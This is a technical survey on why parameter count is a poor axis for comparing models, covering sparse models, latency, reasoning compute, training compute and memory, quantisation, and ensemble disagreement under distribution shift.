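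### Sparse models under distribution shift

There is little evidence on whether total or active parameters matter more under distribution shift, and the results conflict. *MoE-RBench* (2024) trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and tested them on reviews rewritten in other styles. Two mixtures of experts beat their dense counterparts by 1.35 points on ordinary reviews and 2.35 points on rewritten ones. One of them was 0.67 points behind a larger dense model on ordinary reviews but 0.34 points ahead on rewritten ones. If these small differences aren't noise, the mixtures of experts have some effective robustness.

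*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) cites earlier work in which mixtures of experts handled corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet better than matching dense models did. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its mathematical model, each expert handles one kind of input and ignores features irrelevant to that kind, so noise in those features does less harm. The supporting experiments on language models used small classifiers attached to fixed internal activations, so they don't test whether a full-sized mixture of experts is more robust.

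The 2022 review, however, cites work in which mixtures of experts did worse than dense models on text from new domains, and worse after fine-tuning on several common-sense tests. It also compares two mixtures of experts. One had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts but used only as many FLOPs as a 2-billion-parameter dense model. The other had 128 experts and used as many FLOPs as an 11-billion-parameter model. That model had the best fine-tuning results, which suggests that computation per token matters for transfer to new tasks. Sparse and dense models can need very different learning rates and batch sizes, though, so poor settings may explain some of the sparse models' bad results.

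These comparisons concern accuracy or loss. For calibration, an experimenter could repeat Wael's three-way comparison at a larger scale and measure NLL and ECE on shifted data. Parameter count would be a reasonable axis for studying calibration if the mixture of experts scored like the dense model that matches its total parameter count, while FLOPs would be better if it scored like the dense model that matches its active parameter count.

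### Why FLOPs don't determine speed

FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a model does, but a processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and waiting for one layer to finish before starting the next.

Memory traffic is especially important when a language model writes text for one user. For example, a dense model with 10 billion parameters at 16-bit precision has 20 GB of weights. A hypothetical processor that can read 2 trillion bytes and do 400 trillion operations per second would take 10 milliseconds to read those weights for each new token and 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. If it served 100 users at once, it could read the weights once for all of them, and the arithmetic would take 5 milliseconds.

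In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens use different experts. If each token uses two of eight experts chosen at random, a batch of 16 tokens uses 7.9 of the eight on average. A busy server therefore reads nearly all the weights at each step, although each token uses only a fraction of them, so the model can be slower than its active parameter count suggests.

#### Depth and width

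Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small vision transformer by adding layers or by making its layers wider. These are three of the results, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Time per image (ms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 layers | 93 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8% |
| 12 wide layers | 102 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3% |
| 12 wider layers | 173 | 7.80 | 0.68 | 63.3% |

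The deep model leads by 3.5 points at equal FLOPs, but the widest model leads by 1.5 points at nearly equal time. A processor can do the work within a wide layer in parallel, but it has to run 48 layers one after another.

In *The Framework Tax*, Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect for language models on Nvidia processors. With small batches, BERT took roughly the same time to run however much arithmetic it involved. The main processor has to launch each operation on the graphics processor, and launching a small operation takes longer than performing it. Unlike adding layers, widening them doesn't increase the number of launches, so it added no time until the batches were large enough to keep the graphics processor busy.

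Speed also depends on the software that runs the model. For single inputs at 16-bit precision, a system that compiles the model on first use was on average 34% faster than ordinary PyTorch, in which most researchers develop models, and one that compiles it in advance was 71% faster. Fernandez and colleagues expect launch delays to affect more workloads as processors get faster, because the arithmetic will then take up less of the total time.

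In Huynh's comparison of four vision transformers on one consumer graphics card, the model with the fewest parameters and FLOPs was the slowest:

| Model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Images per second | Accuracy (Tiny ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S/36 | 36 | 68 | 48.0 | 24.0 | 86.74% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 12 | 87 | 55.5 | 83.1 | 87.29% |
| Swin-L | 18 | 196 | 103.9 | 36.0 | 91.35% |
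| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 304 | 190.7 | 31.5 | 86.43% |

CaiT is on the Pareto frontier for parameters and accuracy simply because it has the fewest parameters. Only DeiT and Swin remain on the frontier for speed and accuracy.

Dehghani and colleagues found a similar reversal between two families of image classifiers. EfficientNets, which are convolutional networks, had the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or FLOPs, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed on an Nvidia V100. EfficientNet's developers found its designs with an automated search that measured cost in FLOPs, which partly explains why the models do well on that measure.

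#### The calorimeter challenge

Particle physics provides a more extreme case. Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *CaloChallenge 2022*, compared 31 generative models that simulate how particles deposit energy in a detector. These are some results for showers started by pions, a kind of particle, with a graphics processor generating 100 at a time:

| Model | Parameters used in generation (millions) | Time per shower (ms) |
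|---|---|---|
| CaloDiffusion | 0.53 | 76.9 |
| BoloGAN | 0.85 | 1.59 |
| DNNCaloSim | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| CaloINN | 26.6 | 0.44 |
| CaloFlow student | 53.4 | 1.00 |
| CaloFlow teacher | 57.1 | 70.1 |

CaloDiffusion has the fewest parameters of all the pion models but was the second slowest of the 11 that ran on the graphics processor. It is a diffusion model, which runs its network many times in sequence to turn random noise into a shower. It also produced some of the most realistic showers.

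A model with few parameters can generate quickly. On the two larger datasets, MDMA used only 66,416 parameters for generation and was among the fastest models. But its showers were poor, and a classifier could tell them from the reference simulation almost perfectly.

CaloScore, another diffusion model, shows how much the number of steps can affect speed and quality. Two faster versions, trained to imitate it in fewer steps, use the same 14.4 million parameters for generation. On the second dataset, the original took 241 milliseconds per shower, and the faster versions took 32 and 2.5. The faster versions also produced lower-quality showers, which a classifier separated from the reference simulation with AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.973, compared with 0.795 for the original.

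Which processor is faster depends on the model. When generating one pion shower at a time, BoloGAN took 80 milliseconds on a CPU and 210 milliseconds on a GPU, whereas CaloDiffusion took 15 seconds on a CPU and under 6 seconds on a GPU.

### Compute spent on reasoning

A language model can also use more compute per answer by writing out more reasoning first. Generating T tokens takes about 2 × active parameters × T operations, plus those needed to read the prompt and attend to earlier tokens. Generating ten times as many tokens therefore takes at least ten times as much compute, although the parameter count stays the same.

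The extra tokens often improve accuracy only slightly. Feng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Models*, list two methods that shortened the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, one version averaged 543 tokens and got 96.5% right, and the other averaged 289 tokens and got 95.4% right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with reasoning length and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens to hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain. The survey also notes that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones, but this alone doesn't show that length causes mistakes, since hard questions can lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers.

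#### A small model that reasons longer

Feng and colleagues' collection allows a rough comparison of small and large models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The compute column is calculated from the formula above:

| Model | Average tokens | Operations per problem (trillions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 2,209 | 6.6 | 83.9% |
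| 7 billion, from Qwen2.5-Math | 463 | 6.5 | 77.2% |
| 7 billion, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 2,802 | 39 | 92.6% |

The first two models use nearly the same compute, and the small one leads by 6.7 points. Unlike the 7-billion-parameter model in the second row, the small model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 685 billion parameters. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ by 15.4 points, so training and reasoning length together can outweigh a large difference in size. The larger distilled model scores 8.7 points higher than the smaller one but uses about six times the compute. Limiting the larger model to about 470 tokens would make a fairer test of size at equal compute.

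Two models that use equal compute can also take different amounts of time to answer. The small model has to generate 4.8 times as many tokens, one after another. If reading the weights limits speed, each token takes about a fifth as long as in the larger model, so the total times are similar. If launch delays limit speed, as in Fernandez and colleagues' small batches, each token takes about the same time in both models, and the small model could take nearly five times as long overall.

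#### Calibration and reasoning length

Longer reasoning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts were in statements from reports on climate change and on causes of cancer. On average, its confidence in the climate statements was 6 percentage points too high with no reasoning and 21.3 points too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. For the cancer statements, overconfidence rose from 15.6 to 35.6 points with a budget of 320 tokens. These figures measure agreement with experts' confidence, not how often the model's answers were right, so they aren't comparable with the ECEs of question-answering tests.

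*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning depth and found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose as the models reasoned more. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, ECE rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This set of questions excludes any that more reasoning would have corrected, so the result overstates the harm to a user who asks questions of all kinds.

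Experimenters who vary reasoning length also have to decide whether to ask for the model's confidence before or after it reasons, the distinction behind Finlay and colleagues' CALIBER. If a larger reasoning budget raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, confidence stated before reasoning should ideally rise too, so higher confidence isn't necessarily overconfidence.

It is unclear whether a small model that reasons longer is as well calibrated under shift as a larger one that uses the same compute. A test would need to run several sizes of one model family, each with several reasoning budgets, on ordinary and shifted questions. Each size would then appear on the plot as a curve instead of a point.

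### Choosing what to match

Researchers often try to compare designs fairly by holding one resource fixed, such as compute or running time. Their choice of resource determines which question they can answer.

A parameter-matched comparison shows which design does best with a given amount of storage, so it is useful when choosing a model for a phone with limited space. It is unfair to mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, when they are compared with models that use all of them. It is also unfair to encoder-decoder models, which have one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. Such a model has about as many parameters as a single-stack model with the same total number of layers, but needs half the computation. Parameter matching also favours image models with small patches, because their extra computation doesn't appear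 in the parameter count.

A FLOP-matched comparison can show which design does best with a given amount of arithmetic, but it can also put the baseline at a disadvantage. The Perceiver IO paper compares its model, which saves computation by compressing its input, with a version of BERT that uses the same FLOPs. Matching the FLOPs meant shrinking BERT to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Matching FLOPs also ignores memory, so Mixtral counts as equal to a dense model that needs about a quarter as much.

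A latency-matched comparison shows which design gives the best answer within a time limit, on one machine with one set of software. It can penalise a new design that nobody has optimised yet. For example, CaloShowerGAN was the slowest model on the pion data when a graphics processor generated showers in batches of 100, and Krause and colleagues suspect it was slow because it was still part of a larger software system.

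The result also depends on how many inputs the machine processes at once. If a batch of 100 images takes one second, throughput is 100 images per second, but each user waits one second (the latency). Comparing models at equal throughput makes sense for a large overnight job, and at equal latency for a live assistant.

Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting quality against every available efficiency measure and claiming efficiency only for the setup tested. A test of size under distribution shift would then report at least total parameters, active parameters, FLOPs per input and time on a named machine. For reasoning models, it would also report token counts separately for the ordinary and shifted tests, because a model may generate many more tokens when the questions are unfamiliar. Two models that use the same compute on ordinary questions may therefore use very different amounts under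 shift.

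## Counting training time and memory

Two models with the same parameter count can differ more than a hundredfold in training compute. Their memory needs can also differ widely, because training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, and a long prompt can take up more memory than the weights.

### Where 6 × N × D comes from

The formula counts 2N operations per token for the forward pass, which computes the prediction, and 4N for the backward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many because, at every layer, it calculates both how the loss would change with each of the layer's weights and how it would change with each of the layer's inputs. The second result is used in the calculation for the layer below. Each of the two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

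The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) also estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a transformer of standard shape, these comparisons increase the formula's compute estimate by a fraction equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. A model 4,096 wide needs about 8% more compute than the formula gives when the context is 4,096 tokens. With 131,072 tokens, the comparisons take 2.7 times as much compute as the weights do.

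Consider two models with 7 billion parameters, one trained on 140 billion tokens and the other on 15 trillion:

- 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) = 5.9 × 10²¹ operations
- 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

They sit at the same point on the parameter axis, but the second took 107 times as much compute to train.

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The definition of N needs to state whether it includes embedding parameters, because Kaplan and colleagues left them out and the later Chinchilla study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out.

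### From compute-optimal training to long training

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed after training more than 400 models at Google's DeepMind. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and divided each between size and data in different ways. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too little capacity and larger ones were trained on too few tokens. The best size and the best number of tokens grew in roughly equal proportion, so each should rise about 3.2-fold when compute rises tenfold.

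To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as their earlier model, Gopher. The table compares these two with MT-NLG, the largest dense language model of the time, and with Qwen3-8B, whose figures come from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). The last two columns are calculated.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
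|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

Chinchilla did better than both larger models on a wide range of tests, and beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Plotting these three models by parameter count would make it look as if larger models perform worse. Qwen3-8B has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters but took three times the compute to pretrain.

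Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which helps reduce the loss. Halfway through a long run the learning rate is still high, so a checkpoint taken there has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, which made short training look less effective than it is. The same mistake can distort a study of distribution shift that uses intermediate checkpoints in place of models trained on less data.

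Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up for the question they asked. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that their main results survive sizable changes to the parameter counts in the analysis. But the ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It doesn't include the cost of using the model.

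Counting the compute used after training favours smaller models. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to read or generate a token, so if it was trained on D tokens, its lifetime compute is about 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use). Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens each process 10 trillion tokens for users. Training takes about 6 × 10²³ operations for each model. Use adds 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations for the large model and 1.4 × 10²³ for the small one, bringing the totals to 2.0 × 10²⁴ and 7.7 × 10²³. If the small model is good enough for the task, choosing it therefore saves more than half the compute.

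*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes this argument and cites evidence that models can keep improving beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends it to systems that sample several answers to each question, where every extra sample increases the advantage of a small model. (The paper describes Llama 2 7B as trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio. It had about 290 tokens per parameter, which is 14 times the recommended 20.)

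Developers now train models, especially small ones, on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 base models. Among the dense models, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

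At those ratios, a model with 0.5 billion parameters would get 3.4 trillion tokens and one with 50 billion would get 10.5 trillion. The larger model would have 100 times the parameters, 3 times the data and about 310 times the compute, but only 1/32 as much data per parameter. Both the amount of data and the data per parameter therefore vary in a plot of released models by size. The small models have already gained much more of what long training can give, so a weak trend with size could be partly because the large models would still have improved with more data.

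For a mixture of experts, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, DeepSeek-V3 had 22 training tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. It therefore looks compute-optimal if one counts total parameters, but heavily overtrained if one counts only active ones.

### How training length changes a size trend

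*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* also has an experiment that varies model size, the amount of distinct data and repetition separately. The paper proposes a new architecture, but it also reports results for ordinary transformers tuned at every setting. The table gives some of the transformers' results on 37 groups of tasks in bits per byte, which is negative log-likelihood in different units, so lower is better.

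| Parameters | Distinct tokens per parameter | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 12.5 | 1.037 | 0.956 |
| 134 million | 100 | 0.907 | 0.865 |
| 134 million | 400 | 0.863 | 0.837 |
| 271 million | 12.5 | 0.910 | 0.838 |
| 271 million | 100 | 0.802 | 0.762 |

(The ratios leave out embedding parameters.)

With the same number of tokens per parameter and the same number of passes, the larger model always did better. The small model with the most training reached 0.837, matching the 0.838 of the model twice its size with 12.5 tokens per parameter and four passes. However, the small model needed about 5.5 times the compute. Repeated data worked nearly as well as new data here. For the small model, four passes over 100 tokens per parameter gave 0.865, and one pass over 400 gave 0.863.

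The tasks differ from the training text, so these results involve a kind of distribution shift, but the experiment had no matched in-distribution tasks. The results also combine accuracy and calibration in one score, and the models are tiny by current standards.

Released models of the same size can also have very different amounts of training. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) cites two with 135 million parameters: SmolLM, trained on 600 billion tokens, and its successor SmolLM2, trained on 2 trillion. SmolLM2 took more than three times the compute, but a plot against parameter count would put both at the same size.

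For images, Tran and colleagues varied the number of training steps and the size of the pretraining collection. They measured accuracy on ImageNet after showing the model ten labelled examples of each class:

| Pretraining collection | 1 million steps | 2 million steps | 4 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million images | 72.1% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| 4 billion images | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

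Each step used 4,096 images, so 4 million steps covered the smaller collection about 55 times and the larger one about 4 times. Accuracy with the smaller collection stopped improving and was still 73.0% after 8 million steps. Longer training helps less when it repeats the same images many times, so comparisons have to include both the number of steps and the number of distinct images.

These accuracies are for ordinary images, so the effect under shift is an inference. Suppose a developer trained a small model for 1 million steps on the smaller collection and a large one for 4 million steps on the larger collection. By the table, 2.5 points of the large model's lead could come from the difference in training. If both models lay on a line of slope 1 relating shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy, training would also account for 2.5 points under shift, and in a plot of shifted accuracy against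 parameter count those points would look like an effect of size.

Some evidence suggests that gains from longer training carry over to shifted data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text fell along with loss on text like the training data, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. Tran and colleagues found that their image models' loss on the pretraining data had a correlation of −0.97 with their robustness score and −0.76 with their uncertainty score. Models that fit the pretraining data better therefore tended to score higher on both, though more consistently on robustness. These models also differed in size and method, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of training length. Longer pretraining made the large BiT model more accurate on ordinary images but worse calibrated.

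Pretraining compute can also be of little use when the task is very unlike the pretraining data. In Tran and colleagues' test on retina scans, the largest Plex model classified 90.0% of in-distribution images correctly. The best single ResNet-50, a much smaller network trained only on the scans, got 90.9%.

### Why training times are hard to compare

Training time is easy to measure, and on rented machines it is proportional to cost. But it depends on the exact hardware and software. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) calls comparisons of training time between papers "dubious at best".

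A hypothetical processor can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but runs at 40% of that rate in practice. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 437,000 hours on one such processor, or 18 days on 1,000 of them. If slower connections between the processors cut the rate to 30%, the same training would take 24 days, even though the model, the data and the number of operations hadn't changed. Tran and colleagues multiply the time by the number of processors, giving compute in days on a single core of a named Google processor. This accounts for the number of processors, but not for the effects of software or the processor's generation.

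Calendar time is also a poor measure of how training compute has grown. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the most advanced language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Compute has grown much faster than run length because developers have also used more and faster processors.

Dehghani and colleagues point out that a comparison of training time always compares whole training recipes, including the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. MobileNets and EfficientNets, two families of small image classifiers, work well almost exclusively with one optimiser. If a researcher trains every architecture with some other optimiser, these two may seem slow only because it suits them poorly. Counting steps instead of time doesn't solve this, because a single step of some optimisers involves as much work as several ordinary updates.

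#### Gaming the measure

A researcher can make a model appear to need little training compute by choosing settings that give fast early progress. Dehghani and colleagues show training curves for two runs of a large ResNet. The run that lowered its learning rate early was ahead at first but finished with clearly lower accuracy than the run with a longer schedule. Low weight decay had the same effect. In both cases, a reader who saw only the early part of the curves would have chosen the worse settings.

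A related claim is that a new method does almost as well as an old one with a fraction of the training resources. This comparison is unfair if nobody tuned the old method to use fewer resources, because it might also do almost as well with a shorter training schedule.

Some benchmarks, such as MLPerf, measure how long it takes to train a given model to a given quality. This settles many of the choices about how to measure training, but the result applies only to that model and that target. The method that reaches 75% accuracy first may take longer than others to reach 76%, or may never reach it.

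The time a model takes to reach an ordinary accuracy target may be almost useless for predicting how soon it becomes usable under distribution shift. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, models with 95% ordinary accuracy had anywhere from 50% to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. Experimenters studying shift should plot shifted accuracy and calibration against compute, using several complete runs of different lengths for each model size.

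### Repeats and tuning

Published compute figures often cover one training run when the reported result needed several. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) is unusually clear about this. Richman trained models of many sizes to predict how often motor insurance customers make claims. For each model, Richman trained five copies from different random starting points and scored the average of their predictions.

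The study's table of resources lists compute for a single copy of each network. The largest network has 31.8 million parameters and needs 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for one pass through the data. Its score comes from averaging five copies, which together need 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per pass. Richman discloses this and multiplies by five when plotting scores against compute. That figure doesn't account for the number of passes, which could be up to 50, or for any of the exploratory runs. Anyone who uses the averaged model also has to store and run all five copies, about 159 million parameters in total.

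Multiplying every model's cost by five doesn't change which ones are on the study's Pareto frontier. It matters when someone compares these scores with single models from another study. Averaging can also change the order of the models, because some designs gain more from it than others. With half of the training data, the best averaged score belonged to a design called TabM, by a tiny margin. When Richman compared the single copies of the same two models in pairs, the runner-up won all five times. (The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the study doesn't measure shift.)

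In the same table, a model combining a transformer with TabM has 0.29 million parameters but needs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ training operations per pass, more than the 5.1 × 10¹⁵ needed by a TabM model with ten times as many parameters.

Experimenters need to train each model more than once, even though repeats add training time. Teke (2026) found that results for *ufakzeka-1*, a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters, varied as much between random seeds as between all the training recipes tried. If two model sizes are each trained only once, a difference between them could also be due to the random seed.

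Tuning adds to the total training compute. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the search for good training settings used about as much compute as one of the scaling experiments it served. Someone who tries four learning rates with four strengths of weight decay, then repeats the best combination with four more seeds, trains 20 models for each model size. If the large models get a smaller search because each run takes more compute, the comparison favours the small ones.

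### Memory for training and for use

The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB at 16-bit precision. Training takes much more memory because the optimiser keeps extra numbers for each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient (the direction and size of the correction) and another of the gradient's square. In the usual mixed-precision setup, most arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, but the optimiser works with 32-bit ones so that small updates aren't lost to rounding.

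| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Total memory depends on the optimiser. Kaplan and colleagues were short of memory, so they trained their models above 1 billion parameters with Adafactor. It stores the average squared gradients in compressed form, which would save nearly 28 GB in the example. If only the large models in a size comparison use a different optimiser, the comparison varies both optimiser and size.

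Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass will need. Storing one vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers per token in each layer takes 2.1 GB for 8,192 tokens and 32 layers, and a real layer stores many such vectors per token. Activation memory depends on batch size and text length as well as on the model. Sharing weights between layers doesn't reduce it, as Dehghani and colleagues note, because the model still produces separate activations in every layer. A model with few parameters can therefore need nearly as much training memory as a much larger one. Developers can discard activations and recompute them, but recomputing all of them adds another forward pass and raises training compute from about 6ND to 8ND.

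#### The attention cache

During inference, a language model also needs memory to store a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It stores one such pair per token in every key-value head of every layer. A model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128 per layer stores 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, which take up 128 KiB at 16 bits each.

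A prompt of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB (about 17 GB) of cache, which is more than the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. Ten users with prompts that long need 160 GiB of cache but only one copy of the weights.

Models with similar parameter counts can have caches of very different sizes. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, so its cache takes 4.5 GiB for a full context of 32,768 tokens. Its 32 query heads share the 8 sets of keys and values. If each query head had its own set, the cache would take 18 GiB, more than the model's 16.4 GB of weights. The memory used by recurrent models such as RWKV7 doesn't grow with the length of the text.

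Reasoning also adds to the cache, because the model stores keys and values for every token it generates. If unfamiliar questions lead to longer reasoning, peak memory will be higher under shift than on the ordinary test.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, which reduces memory without changing the parameter count. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Quantisation methods usually split the weights into small groups, each with its own scale, so that these values fit the weights more closely. If every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, the average is 4.5 bits per weight, and 7 billion parameters take 3.9 GB instead of the 14 GB they take at 16 bits.

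A larger model can take less memory than a smaller one if its weights are stored at lower precision. A 20-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per weight takes 11 GB, less than the 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Someone choosing a model for a 12 GB device should plot each model at each available precision as a separate point, with memory on the horizontal axis. Each point needs its own measurements of accuracy and calibration, because rounding the weights changes the model's outputs.

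Rounding could matter more under distribution shift, because a shifted test set often has more close decisions between classes. Suppose that in a two-class problem, rounding lowers the predicted class's logit by 0.3 relative to the other's. A prediction with 95% confidence falls to 93%, but one with 55% confidence falls to 48%, so the model switches to the other class. If the original confidences were calibrated, though, each such switch replaces an answer that has a 55% chance of being right with one that has a 45% chance, so many answers could change with little effect on accuracy.

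Similar accuracy doesn't show that a quantised model behaves like the original. An experimenter can also count how many answers changed, separately for ordinary and shifted data, and compare the two versions' NLL and ECE. Rounding may also change average confidence, so the quantised model should have its own fitted temperature. If only the large models in a comparison are quantised, perhaps because they wouldn't otherwise fit in memory, the trend with size includes the effect of rounding.

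The cache can be quantised independently of the weights. Storing keys and values at 8 bits would halve the 16 GiB in the earlier example. The rounding errors would affect long prompts most, so short test questions might not reveal them.

### What to report beside parameter count

| What to report | What parameter count alone leaves out |
|---|---|
| Tokens or images processed, and how many were distinct | Length of training and amount of repetition |
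| Training compute, and which parameters the estimate counts | Differences of a hundredfold or more at one size |
| Processor-hours, processor type and software | Actual training time and cost |
| Learning-rate schedule, and whether the scores come from complete runs | Settings that favour early progress |
| Number of tuning runs and seeds, and whether a score is for one model or an average | Compute spent outside the listed run |
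| Peak training memory, with optimiser and batch size | Gradients, optimiser averages and activations |
| Peak memory in use, with context length and number of users | The attention cache |
| Bits per weight and per cached value | Quantisation |

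## Choosing between one large model and several smaller ones on the same budget

A developer with a budget of 4 billion parameters can train one large model, or train four 1-billion-parameter models and average their predictions. Averaging usually makes an ensemble more accurate than its members, and disagreement among the members can be a sign that an answer is unreliable. But a single model four times as large is usually more accurate than the small ones too. In a large comparison of language models from 2026, the single larger model usually did better on ordinary text, while many ensembles did better on specialised text such as chess games and music notation. A developer who only wants better calibration may need neither option, because temperature scaling one model can bring most of the improvement with very little compute.

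### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points mostly agree on familiar inputs, because the same examples constrain all of them. Their predictions can differ more on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement can therefore indicate epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a dog from a wolf.

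The usual measure of disagreement, which Kirsch (2024) uses in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, compares two entropies. The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have 50% each. Disagreement is then

H(average of the members' predictions) − average of the members' own H.

This is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member, or how much one would learn about the prediction by finding out which member made it. Here is an example with two models and two photographs:

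| Photograph | Model 1, "dog" | Model 2, "dog" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very blurred | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Sharp, but an unfamiliar breed | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for both photographs, but the models' predictions differ only for the photograph of the unfamiliar breed. If a single model gave 50% to each class, its prediction would not show whether the photograph was ambiguous or the breed was unfamiliar.

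Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that they all share. If two members both give "dog" a 90% probability for a photograph of a wolf, their disagreement about that label is zero.

### Why disagreement can shrink as models grow

Kirsch starts from a case where disagreement must shrink. Suppose a researcher trains 24 networks, sorts them into groups, averages the predictions within each group and measures disagreement between the groups. Each group's average estimates the same quantity, the average prediction over all possible training runs. Larger groups give better estimates, so their averages differ less. If the differences are small, two groups of 12 should disagree about a twelfth as much as two single networks. The 24 networks still differ as much as before, but most of the disagreement is now within the groups, which isn't measured.

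A single wide network may behave like an ensemble of smaller ones. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, which could average out their differences before they reach the final prediction. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling. If it occurs, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members will agree with each other more than the members of an ensemble of narrow networks.

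An experiment with 24 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 showed the grouping effect clearly. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, disagreement between groups fell as the groups got larger. The disagreement also became slightly less useful for telling the house numbers from ordinary test images.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and widened their layers by various factors. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the networks in wider ensembles disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. The wider ensembles were still slightly better at telling clothing from digits, because their disagreement remained higher on the clothing. A disagreement threshold set using narrow networks would miss more of the clothing if applied to wide ones, even though the wide networks rank the images at least as well.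 The threshold has to be set again for each model size.

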